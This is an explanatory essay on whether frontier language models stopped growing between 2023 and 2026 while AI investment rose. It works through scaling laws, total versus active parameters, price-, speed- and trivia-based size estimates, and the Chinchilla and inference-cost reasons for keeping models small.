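# Does a pause in AI model size mean that scaling has stalled while investment keeps growing?

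## What would it mean for AI scaling to stall?

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a model by making it larger, training it on more data and using more computation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, attributes most of the advances in AI over about a decade to larger training runs. From about 2023 to 2025, however, the leading models seem to have stopped growing in size, while companies spent steeply rising sums on AI chips and data centres. Some observers concluded from the flat sizes that scaling had stalled, and others concluded from the spending that it was going well, but the two groups were often talking about different things.

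### Basic terms

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model's size is its number of parameters. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, to process each token, so it has two sizes, its total parameter count and its active parameter count.

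Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, usually the larger stage, the model learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters when it predicts wrongly. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use. Developers show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result.

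Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Developers can also use more computing power at this stage, by letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Training compute is the number of FLOP used in a released model's final training run. R&D compute also includes experiments, failed runs and synthetic data generation. Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The same chips can be used for training, experiments or inference, so capex alone is not enough to determine how much training a company is doing.

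### How size and compute are related

A simple rule connects a model's size to its training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Passing one token forward through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

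Take Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. (The paper's own figure is 5.76 × 10^23, so the rule is a little rough.) Gopher is four times the size of Chinchilla, but the two took about the same amount of compute to train.

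For sparse models, N should count only the active parameters, as it does in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a database of AI models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that the V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the rule gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameters would overstate the compute by a factor of about 33.

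Chinchilla is not sparse, so all 70 billion of its parameters are active. V4-Pro has about 23 times as many total parameters as Chinchilla, 30% fewer active ones, and about 16 times the training compute. Which model is bigger depends on whether total or active parameters are counted, so anyone who claims that models have stopped growing needs to specify which count they are using.

### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

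A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data and compute grow. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve, with no sign of a break at the upper end. When a developer divides compute sensibly between parameters and data, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of compute.

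With that exponent, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The loss falls smoothly, but by a smaller amount each time, because each cut applies to a smaller number. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12, with each step taking ten times the compute of the one before.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calculates from the formula that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The essay calls this "poor but predictable scaling", which seems fair. Yet small reductions in loss have accompanied large improvements in what models can do. By the essay's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the GPT model before it. An exponent of 0.05 implies that a 70-fold increase reduces the loss by about 19%, but people who used these models noticed a larger improvement than that.

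Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a different formula, with separate terms for parameters and data and a constant that no amount of scaling removes:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constant E represents the unpredictability of text itself, since even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose. As the loss approaches this minimum, each tenfold increase in scale reduces the loss by a smaller percentage as well as a smaller absolute amount. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, find that a law with an underlying exponent of about 1/3 can look, at large scale, like one with an exponent between 0.05 and 0.10. So a developer whose gains shrink with each increase in scale may be seeing what the law predicts.

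A scaling law predicts diminishing returns, so they do not by themselves show a stall. A loss clearly above the predicted curve would be evidence that returns had stalled. That could happen, because the curve is only a fit to past experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating it as a universal theorem, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually".

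A separate complaint is about the resources scaling requires. Succi and colleagues reserve the word "wall" for the case where more resources make a model worse, and they accept that nobody has hit one. They still consider the present regime unsustainable because the resources needed for each further improvement grow so fast. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) concludes that progress can continue if hardware, algorithms and systems keep getting more efficient. Both positions are compatible with the scaling law being exactly right.

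### Three meanings of "stall"

People who say that scaling has stalled may mean that an input (parameters, tokens, training compute or money) has stopped growing. They may also mean that the return on an input has fallen below its earlier trend, or that models' capabilities have stopped improving. The autumn 2024 headlines about the death of scaling were mainly about returns, though readers could easily take them as news about capabilities. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that companies were reportedly getting too little from larger pretraining runs.

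An input can stop growing, or even shrink, while models keep improving. Chinchilla had 75% fewer parameters than Gopher and used about the same compute, but it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests because Gopher had far too many parameters for the amount of text it saw. The same can happen with training compute. Bengio and colleagues judge that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less of it than the earlier GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still outscores GPT-4.5 on several tests, including a set of PhD-level science questions.

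Returns to scaling can fall below the trend while inputs and capabilities both keep rising. Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten times as much compute as its last one and expects the loss to drop from 3.00 to 2.67, but it only drops to 2.80. The return is well below trend, yet the new model is still better than the old one. If post-training has also improved, users may not notice a slowdown.

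A halt in capabilities alone is harder to illustrate with past examples, but the formulas allow it because they describe error in predicting text. Compute could grow and the loss could fall as predicted while doing little to help models with tasks such as finishing a long software project. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau before 2030 plausible despite heavy investment, but they also consider continued progress and rapid acceleration plausible.

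Capabilities can also jump without an increase in inputs. Models suddenly became better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a similar example from programming. Raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%, and extrapolation suggested that a trillion-dollar model would reach only 90%. The record pass rates were already above those figures because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models.

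The three affect one another over time. Poor returns give developers a reason to stop adding inputs, and if developers stop adding them and nothing else takes their place, capabilities should eventually level off. Both popular arguments about scaling depend on such links.

### The argument from model size

1. The leading models stopped growing.
2. Developers enlarge their models whenever it pays.
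3. So enlarging models no longer pays.
4. So AI progress will slow.

CSET made an early version of this argument when it saw initial signs that diminishing returns were "already dampening the drive for ever-larger models".

Parameter counts bear on premise 1, and the difference between total and active parameters can change the answer.

Premise 2 is about incentives, and I think most of the trouble is here, in the word "pays".

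*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a firm that can charge more for a better model but must pay for about 6 FLOP per parameter for every training token and 2 for every token it serves to customers. Profit peaks at a finite model size, so the firm stops there even though a larger model would be better. It moves to larger sizes as computation gets cheaper. In such a case, step 3 would be true and the scaling law would still hold.

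A developer may also want to train a larger model but be unable to. The data analyst Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them. Evidence on chip supply, inference costs and runs that developers delay for safety reasons is relevant to premise 2. Direct comparisons of larger and smaller pretraining runs test step 3 without reference to developers' incentives.

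Step 4 follows from step 3 only if no other source of progress can make up the difference. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at inference. Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, takes this into account in a version of the argument that starts from a stall in pretraining compute rather than model size, and adds that reinforcement learning also scales poorly. Ord concludes that compute scaling will deliver less progress than one might have thought, and that more of the remaining progress will come from inference. Both versions can be tested against measurements of capabilities over the years when model size was flat.

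### The argument from investment

1. Investment in AI chips and data centres keeps growing.
2. Investors would stop if scaling had failed.
3. So scaling works.

In *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument when talk of scaling hitting a wall was at its height. They cited the building plans of Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Google as a sign that their leaders were "unwavering in their conviction that scaling laws are alive and well". They also argued on technical grounds, mainly that post-training and inference offered new ways to turn compute into performance.

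Capital spending figures are relevant to premise 1, as is evidence on how much of that money goes to training. A data centre built to serve existing customers is weak evidence about the next, larger model.

Premise 2 assumes that investors know whether scaling works and act on it. The investor David Cahn doubts this in his 2025 essay *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*. He finds a growing gap between the probability of human-level AI implied by the spending and the probability implied by scientists' own reasoning. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* suggests that companies may also spend to defend against rivals, in which case "overbuilding may be perfectly rational". It also observes that the new data centres will make it possible to test scaling laws. If so, companies are committing some of this money before anyone knows the results of those tests, so that spending cannot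 be evidence of what the results will be.

Whether the spending is rational depends heavily on demand. Under Hao and Merrill's starting assumption, firms currently spend more on training than would maximise their profits. That spending fits their economic model only if the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to an AI model's quality, and only while data remain plentiful and hardware keeps improving. Revenue figures therefore also bear on premise 2.

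The conclusion that "scaling works" is ambiguous in the same way as "stall". It could mean that the loss still follows the scaling curve, that larger models earn back their cost, or that capabilities are still rising. An investor could be right about one of these and wrong about another.

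## Did frontier models stop getting bigger?

The argument from model size rests on the claim that the leading models stopped growing. Up to 2023 they had been growing very fast. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later, about 1,500 times as many. OpenAI did not publish a count for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but the usual estimate is 1.8 trillion.

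Erdil (2024) argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an Epoch AI newsletter issue, that the largest models then shrank. Sizes had risen tenfold in the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At that pace, the largest models of December 2024 would have had about 8 trillion parameters (Erdil says close to 10). Erdil estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. If these estimates are right, the best models of late 2024 were between a quarter and a ninth of GPT-4's size.

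Some of the evidence came from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. By late 2024, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, outscored the original GPT-4, a much larger model, on an index that combines many tests. So OpenAI could have shrunk its own models without making them worse. Erdil argued that it had, based on what OpenAI charged and how fast its models ran.

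### Estimating size from price and speed

To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, which for a single user usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a chip reads 5 trillion bytes per second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H200, and each parameter takes up one byte. The chip can then read 200 billion active parameters 25 times a second, so a user receives at most 25 tokens per second. Splitting the work across eight chips could raise that limit to 200, though the time they spend communicating would lower the actual rate. For a model with eight times as many active parameters, the limit on the same eight chips would be 25 again.

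The operator can cut costs by serving many users at once, because one read of the parameters then produces a token for each user, but larger batches mean that each user receives tokens more slowly. Each model size therefore has its own trade-off between speed and cost per token, which is worse for larger models. An outsider who knows a model's speed and price can estimate which sizes the operator could afford to serve at that speed and price.

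Erdil estimates that GPT-4o has a little over 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4, but warns that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The estimate is based on speed and price. OpenAI served the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with an Epoch model of the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down copies of it, on H200 chips at $3 an hour. Only a model far smaller than GPT-4 could comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second, and the size estimate assumes plausible profit margins.

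Erdil's figure of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain, a guess that fits the model's price and speed. Anthropic served Sonnet at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million tokens. A very well-optimised system might just break even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. Anthropic presumably charges more than its costs, so Sonnet should be smaller than GPT-4. Sonnet also slowed little on very long inputs.

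One weakness is that outsiders don't know the profit margin. Another is that Erdil's comparison used shrunken copies of GPT-4, which presumably keep its ratio of total to active parameters. If GPT-4o is sparser than GPT-4, it could have more total parameters than a shrunken copy that runs at the same speed.

This problem has grown since 2024, and price is now a poor guide to a model's total size. Once a developer links enough chips to hold an entire sparse model in their combined memory, its total parameter count has little effect on the cost per token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters at $15 per million output tokens, the same price as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. K3 has seven times the parameters that Erdil guessed for Sonnet. Newer chips explain part of why K3 can match Sonnet's price.

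K3 also allowed a small test of outside estimates, this time of active parameters. When it launched, the DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that it used 50 billion parameters per token. The true number is 104 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The estimate was too low even though K3's total of 2.8 trillion parameters was public. K3 sends each token through 16 of its 896 "experts" (interchangeable blocks of parameters), and 16/896 of 2.8 trillion is exactly 50 billion, so the estimate probably used that fraction and left out the parameters that every token passes through.

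### Estimating size from obscure facts

Another way to estimate a model's size is to ask it trivia questions. To give the year a minor college opened, a model must have stored that fact, whereas it can derive the answer to a mathematics problem. Each parameter can store only a few bits of information, so the number of obscure facts a model can recall sets a rough minimum on its size.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turned this idea into a test of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest include the capital of Portugal, and the hardest include the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li gave the test to open-weight models of known size and fitted a straight line:

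A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

Here A is the model's score and N is its number of parameters in billions. In the current version α is 0.159, so a model with ten times the parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. Solving for N gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, a number that spread quickly on Twitter.

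Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in the LessWrong post *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran Li's code and found two serious problems. One was in the scoring, which deducted a point for every wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so they should have scored well below zero. According to the paper, negative scores were kept, but the code counted any tier with a negative score as zero. This raised the small models' scores and flattened the line relating score to model size, from about 28 points per tenfold increase in size to about 15, so each extra point implied a larger increase in parameters. A model that scored 15 points above a known one-trillion-parameter model would be estimated at about 10 trillion parameters on the flattened line and 3.4 trillion on the steeper one.

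Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions, most of them hard, as ambiguous or wrong. One was about which country contains Cape Simpson, but there are capes with that name in Greenland, Alaska and Antarctica. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 sixfold, to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They are not confident in this estimate, and take the size of the drop as a sign that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices.

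Li largely agreed. In a reply under the post, Li said that AI agents had helped produce the paper, code and data in about four days. Li's estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring choices. Li wrote that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. The revised paper does not penalize wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions. It puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion, with a 90% band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

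Even the wide band may be too narrow for some models. Only two of the models used to fit the line have more than about a trillion parameters, so Li's largest estimates are extrapolations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 17 points more when it reasoned before answering, which on Li's line is equivalent to a twelvefold increase in size, though the model's size did not change. Models that often decline to answer also score lower, which reduces their estimated size. Li's estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of the estimate for Opus 4.5, and Li attributes the difference to more frequent refusals.

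The basic idea is better supported than the numbers. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that trivia scores rise steadily with size among open-weight models, and that newer models do no better on trivia than older ones of the same size. Scores on reasoning tests, however, have risen quickly at a fixed size. The trivia test is therefore more useful for comparing the sizes of two models than for measuring the size of one.

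Li's method can therefore serve as a check on Erdil's estimates. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters on Li's line. By this estimate, GPT-4o is smaller by a factor of 1.6, compared with Erdil's factor of 8. The error bands are wide enough to include Erdil's figures for both models, so both methods indicate that OpenAI's flagship shrank, but they don't establish by how much.

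### Closed models since 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The *Models Table*, a catalogue of more than 800 language models on LifeArchitect.ai, gives it 4.5 trillion parameters. Such numbers are guesses for closed models, as suggested by the catalogue's identical figure of exactly 3 trillion for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Every number in the following comparison is a guess or an estimate.

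| Closed model | *Models Table* guess | Li's estimate (90% band) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 trillion | 2.2 trillion (0.7–6.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4 trillion | 3.0 trillion (0.9–9.6) |
| GPT-5 | 3 trillion | 2.0 trillion (0.6–6.3) |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | 2.0 trillion (0.6–6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 trillion | 0.8 trillion (0.3–2.7) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 trillion | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) |

Three of the six guesses fall outside Li's bands, two below and one above. Closed models can appear to have grown or shrunk in 2025, depending on which estimates are used.

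The most striking model size reported for 2026 is 10 trillion parameters, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. TechInsights (2026), an analyst firm, repeats the figure as an estimate, and the *Models Table* lists the same number, but neither explains how it was derived, so it is best treated as a rumour. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for the Mythos preview, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The higher price suggests a larger model, but a company with too few chips and no close rival could also charge that much for a smaller one.

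The evidence that GPT-5.5 is a larger model is somewhat better. OpenAI's standard models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72% on Li's test, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences in how readily they refuse to answer. A jump of more than 10 points is hard to explain without a larger model, though it doesn't show exactly how large the model is.

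### Open-weight models and the Chinese trillion

The parameter totals for open-weight models are much more reliable, and they kept rising. By the catalogue's figures, DeepSeek's main model grew from 236 billion parameters to 685 billion during 2024, stayed at that size through 2025, then reached 1.6 trillion with V4-Pro in April 2026. The GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) grew from 355 billion in mid-2025 to 744 billion in early 2026. Alibaba's main open Qwen models had 72 billion parameters in 2024, 235 billion in 2025 and 397 billion in 2026.

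Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had a trillion parameters. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026) reports the same size for its successor, K2.5, in January 2026. K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion. It seems to be the first open-weight model above GPT-4's estimated size, more than three years after GPT-4 came out.

Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes a general shift to trillion-parameter models among Chinese developers, including Xiaomi. Alibaba was among the first to pass a trillion parameters, with Qwen3-Max-Preview in September 2025. European developers have moved the same way. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the French company Mistral previewed the trillion-parameter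 Large 4 in October 2026.

### Total and active parameters

Nearly all of these recent models are sparse, and their active counts have a very different history.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 123 billion | 123 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
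| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion |

Mistral's flagship grew eightfold in total parameters between Large 2 and Large 4, while the number of active parameters, those used per token, fell by 60%. Alibaba's Qwen also grew by one measure and shrank by the other between 2025 and 2026. Even K3, the largest model in the table, uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did in 2020.

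Training compute depends on active parameters, but total parameters are a better guide to how much a model knows. Li found that among sparse models, total counts explain 67% of the variation in trivia scores and active counts only 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think this gap is partly an artefact, because most models in the sample had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, so active counts varied little. They still found that a sparse model with 600 billion total parameters knows about as much as an ordinary model with 600 billion parameters.

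Estimates of closed models based on price and speed reflect active parameters more closely, while those based on trivia scores reflect total parameters. If a developer moved to a sparser design, its model could therefore appear smaller by the first method and larger by the second. That may be why the *Models Table*, which matches Erdil's figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lists GPT-4.1 at far below Li's estimate.

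### Has growth been only 5% a year since 2021?

A finding by the market research firm Omdia suggests a much longer pause. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026) reports that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. That article is dated 25 May 2026, but Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported the same finding on 27 April, so the analysis predates Kimi K3 and possibly DeepSeek-V4.

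Neither account lists the models that Omdia counted, but the growth rate narrows the options. Growth of 5% a year from the start of 2021 to April 2026 comes to about 29%. If Omdia had started from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the frontier would now be at about 226 billion, which is far too low when anyone could download a trillion-parameter Kimi model. If it had started from 1.6 trillion, the size of Google's Switch Transformer in January 2021, the frontier would now be at about 2.1 trillion, which is believable.

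Omdia's baseline was therefore probably a very sparse model of this kind. The Switch Transformer was a research demonstration that few people would have called the leading model of its day. A comparison that starts from such a model puts the large jump in size before 2021 and misses the later growth, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in the models people used.

The choice of starting model can produce almost any answer. Here is the yearly growth in total parameters from four of them to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026:

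| Starting model | Total parameters | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, as of January 2021 | 175 billion | +52% |
| Switch Transformer, January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 0% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | −4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 405 billion | +119% |

The growth rate also depends on the end point. If we used Claude Mythos, which is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters, instead of V4-Pro, growth from the Switch Transformer would be about 40% a year.

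Any count that relies on published sizes is also missing data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, but also that the frontier labs have stopped reporting them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the companies most likely to have the largest models. If they enlarged their models without disclosing it, the published record would still look flat.

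Omdia's 5% figure is thus compatible with a long plateau in the largest size anyone has claimed for a model. It is weak evidence about the leading models and no evidence about what happened between 2023 and 2026.

### Erdil's two forecasts

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because some of the causes, such as the surge in demand after GPT-4, were unlikely to repeat. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He thought these models would probably be released in the first half of 2025.

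Li's central estimates for GPT-5, Grok 3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lie between 2 and 3 trillion parameters, just above the 1.8 trillion usually given for GPT-4. All four uncertainty bands extend below 1 trillion, so the estimates are weak evidence that these models are larger than GPT-4. Comparing trivia scores directly is fairer. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, GPT-5 and the two Grok models scored 76% to 77%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 70.7%, but only when it reasoned first. Since newer models do not score higher at a given size, these results suggest that most of the next generation of closed models were larger than GPT-4. The forecast probably came true for the models Erdil had in mind, though GPT-5 arrived a little late, in August. The open-weight models of early 2025 were much smaller than GPT-4.

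Erdil also gave a 60% chance that frontier sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after those releases. That period ends in 2028, so the forecast is still unresolved. Tenfold growth from 2 or 3 trillion parameters would mean models of 20 to 30 trillion, and the highest figure reported so far is a rumoured 10 trillion for Mythos. But Moonshot's largest model grew 2.8-fold in a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 27 months. A probability of about 60% still seems reasonable.

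### How long did the pause last?

If the pause is the time without a new record for total parameters among the leading models, it began with GPT-4 in March 2023 and probably ended a little under two years later with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That end date depends on a guess about GPT-4.5's size. If the guess is badly wrong and the models of mid-2025 were also no larger than GPT-4, the pause lasted about three years, until GPT-5.5 and Mythos in spring 2026.

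The period in which flagships were smaller than their predecessors was shorter. Erdil treats Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, as one of the older, larger models, so the smaller generation began with GPT-4o in May 2024 and was replaced within about a year. By total parameters, open-weight models had no such period, since their record size rose in 2024, 2025 and 2026. By active parameters, no model in the table above has come close to Llama 3.1's 405 billion, so the decline after Llama 3.1 has not reversed.

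GPT-4o was very likely smaller than GPT-4, judging by its price, speed and trivia scores. The largest closed models of 2026 likely have more total parameters than GPT-4, though this is less certain. It is not known whether they also use more parameters for each token.

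## Why would a developer stop enlarging its models?

OpenAI very likely made its flagship model smaller between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That would be good evidence that scaling had stalled if OpenAI did it because larger models were hardly any better. But a developer can have other reasons to keep a model small, and several applied in 2023 and 2024.

### The Chinchilla correction

The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only about 1.8 times as many training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to check this, and concluded in 2022 that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. In practice that meant about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher, a model trained before the correction.

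A developer who adopted the new rule would build a smaller model with the same compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, Gopher's compute is enough to train a model with about 65 billion parameters, instead of Gopher's 280 billion. The compute-optimal size grows with the square root of compute, so the developer would need about 19 times as much compute before 280 billion parameters became optimal. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the compute of the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the developer's models would take almost two years to return to their old size, about as long as the shorter estimate of the pause.

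The timing fits OpenAI less well, because Hoffmann and colleagues published their result a year before GPT-4 came out, and OpenAI may already have taken it into account. Erdil counts the correction among the reasons models later shrank, but it is hard to say how much it contributed. The correction gave developers a better model from the same compute, so it raised the return on compute and isn't evidence of falling returns. A developer also makes this correction only once, so it can't keep models small for long.

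The Chinchilla paper contained a mistake of its own. It estimated the best ratio of data to parameters in three ways, and the third, which used the formula with separate terms for parameters and data, disagreed with the others. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded its constants too much. The paper's margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is:

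L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This version gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. It can also be used to calculate what a developer gives up by choosing a smaller model.

### The cost of serving customers

The compute-optimal model is the best one for a given amount of training compute. It ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add that cost:

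lifetime compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

Here T is the number of tokens the model processes for customers over its life, including prompts and answers. Sardana and colleagues fix the model's quality and minimize the total compute. Both terms contain N, so a smaller model uses less compute on every token. To match a larger model's quality, though, it has to train on more data than is compute-optimal, which is called overtraining.

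Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the corrected formula predicts a loss of about 1.974. Halving the number of parameters raises the parameter term from 0.0815 to 0.1037. To keep the same loss, the data term has to fall from 0.0752 to 0.0530, which takes about 3.6 trillion tokens.

Training this smaller model takes 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10^23, or about 30% more. But it uses 70 billion fewer FLOP for each token it serves, so the developer recovers the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which takes a little over eight months at ten billion tokens a day. The developer probably recovers the extra money sooner, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory when they generate text, which makes each FLOP cost more than in training.

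The saving depends on demand, and a developer can go too far. All three models in this comparison have the same predicted loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetime compute, 10 trillion tokens served | Lifetime compute, 100 trillion tokens served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 14.6 × 10^24 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
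| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 19 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^24 |

The 35-billion-parameter model is the cheapest of the three at 10 trillion served tokens and the smallest model is the most expensive, but at 100 trillion the smallest is the cheapest. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla with any amount of data.

Sardana and colleagues get a similar result with the original, uncorrected constants. For a model that will serve 10 trillion tokens, they find that replacing a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13.6-billion-parameter one trained on 2.84 times as much data reduces lifetime compute by 28%. They assume the developer can predict demand before training starts. A company that underestimates demand will build too large a model, which may have happened with GPT-4. Erdil thinks the surge of interest after ChatGPT far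 exceeded what AI companies had expected.

Sardana and colleagues also tested extreme overtraining. They trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would predict. The 35-billion-parameter model in the table has about 100 tokens per parameter, which is near the edge of the range that Hoffmann and colleagues studied. The 20-billion-parameter model has about 800, well outside that range, so it would probably need more than 16 trillion tokens.

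Other researchers have tried to improve the formula. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) finds that fitting it accurately requires data from overtrained models, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new form that mostly extrapolates better than Chinchilla's. The break-even point of 2.5 trillion tokens is therefore approximate, but there is little doubt about the direction of the effect.

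### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the 6ND rule, which estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, compute rose 7.5-fold, from 8.4 × 10^23 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Parameter counts alone would not have shown that Meta was still scaling.

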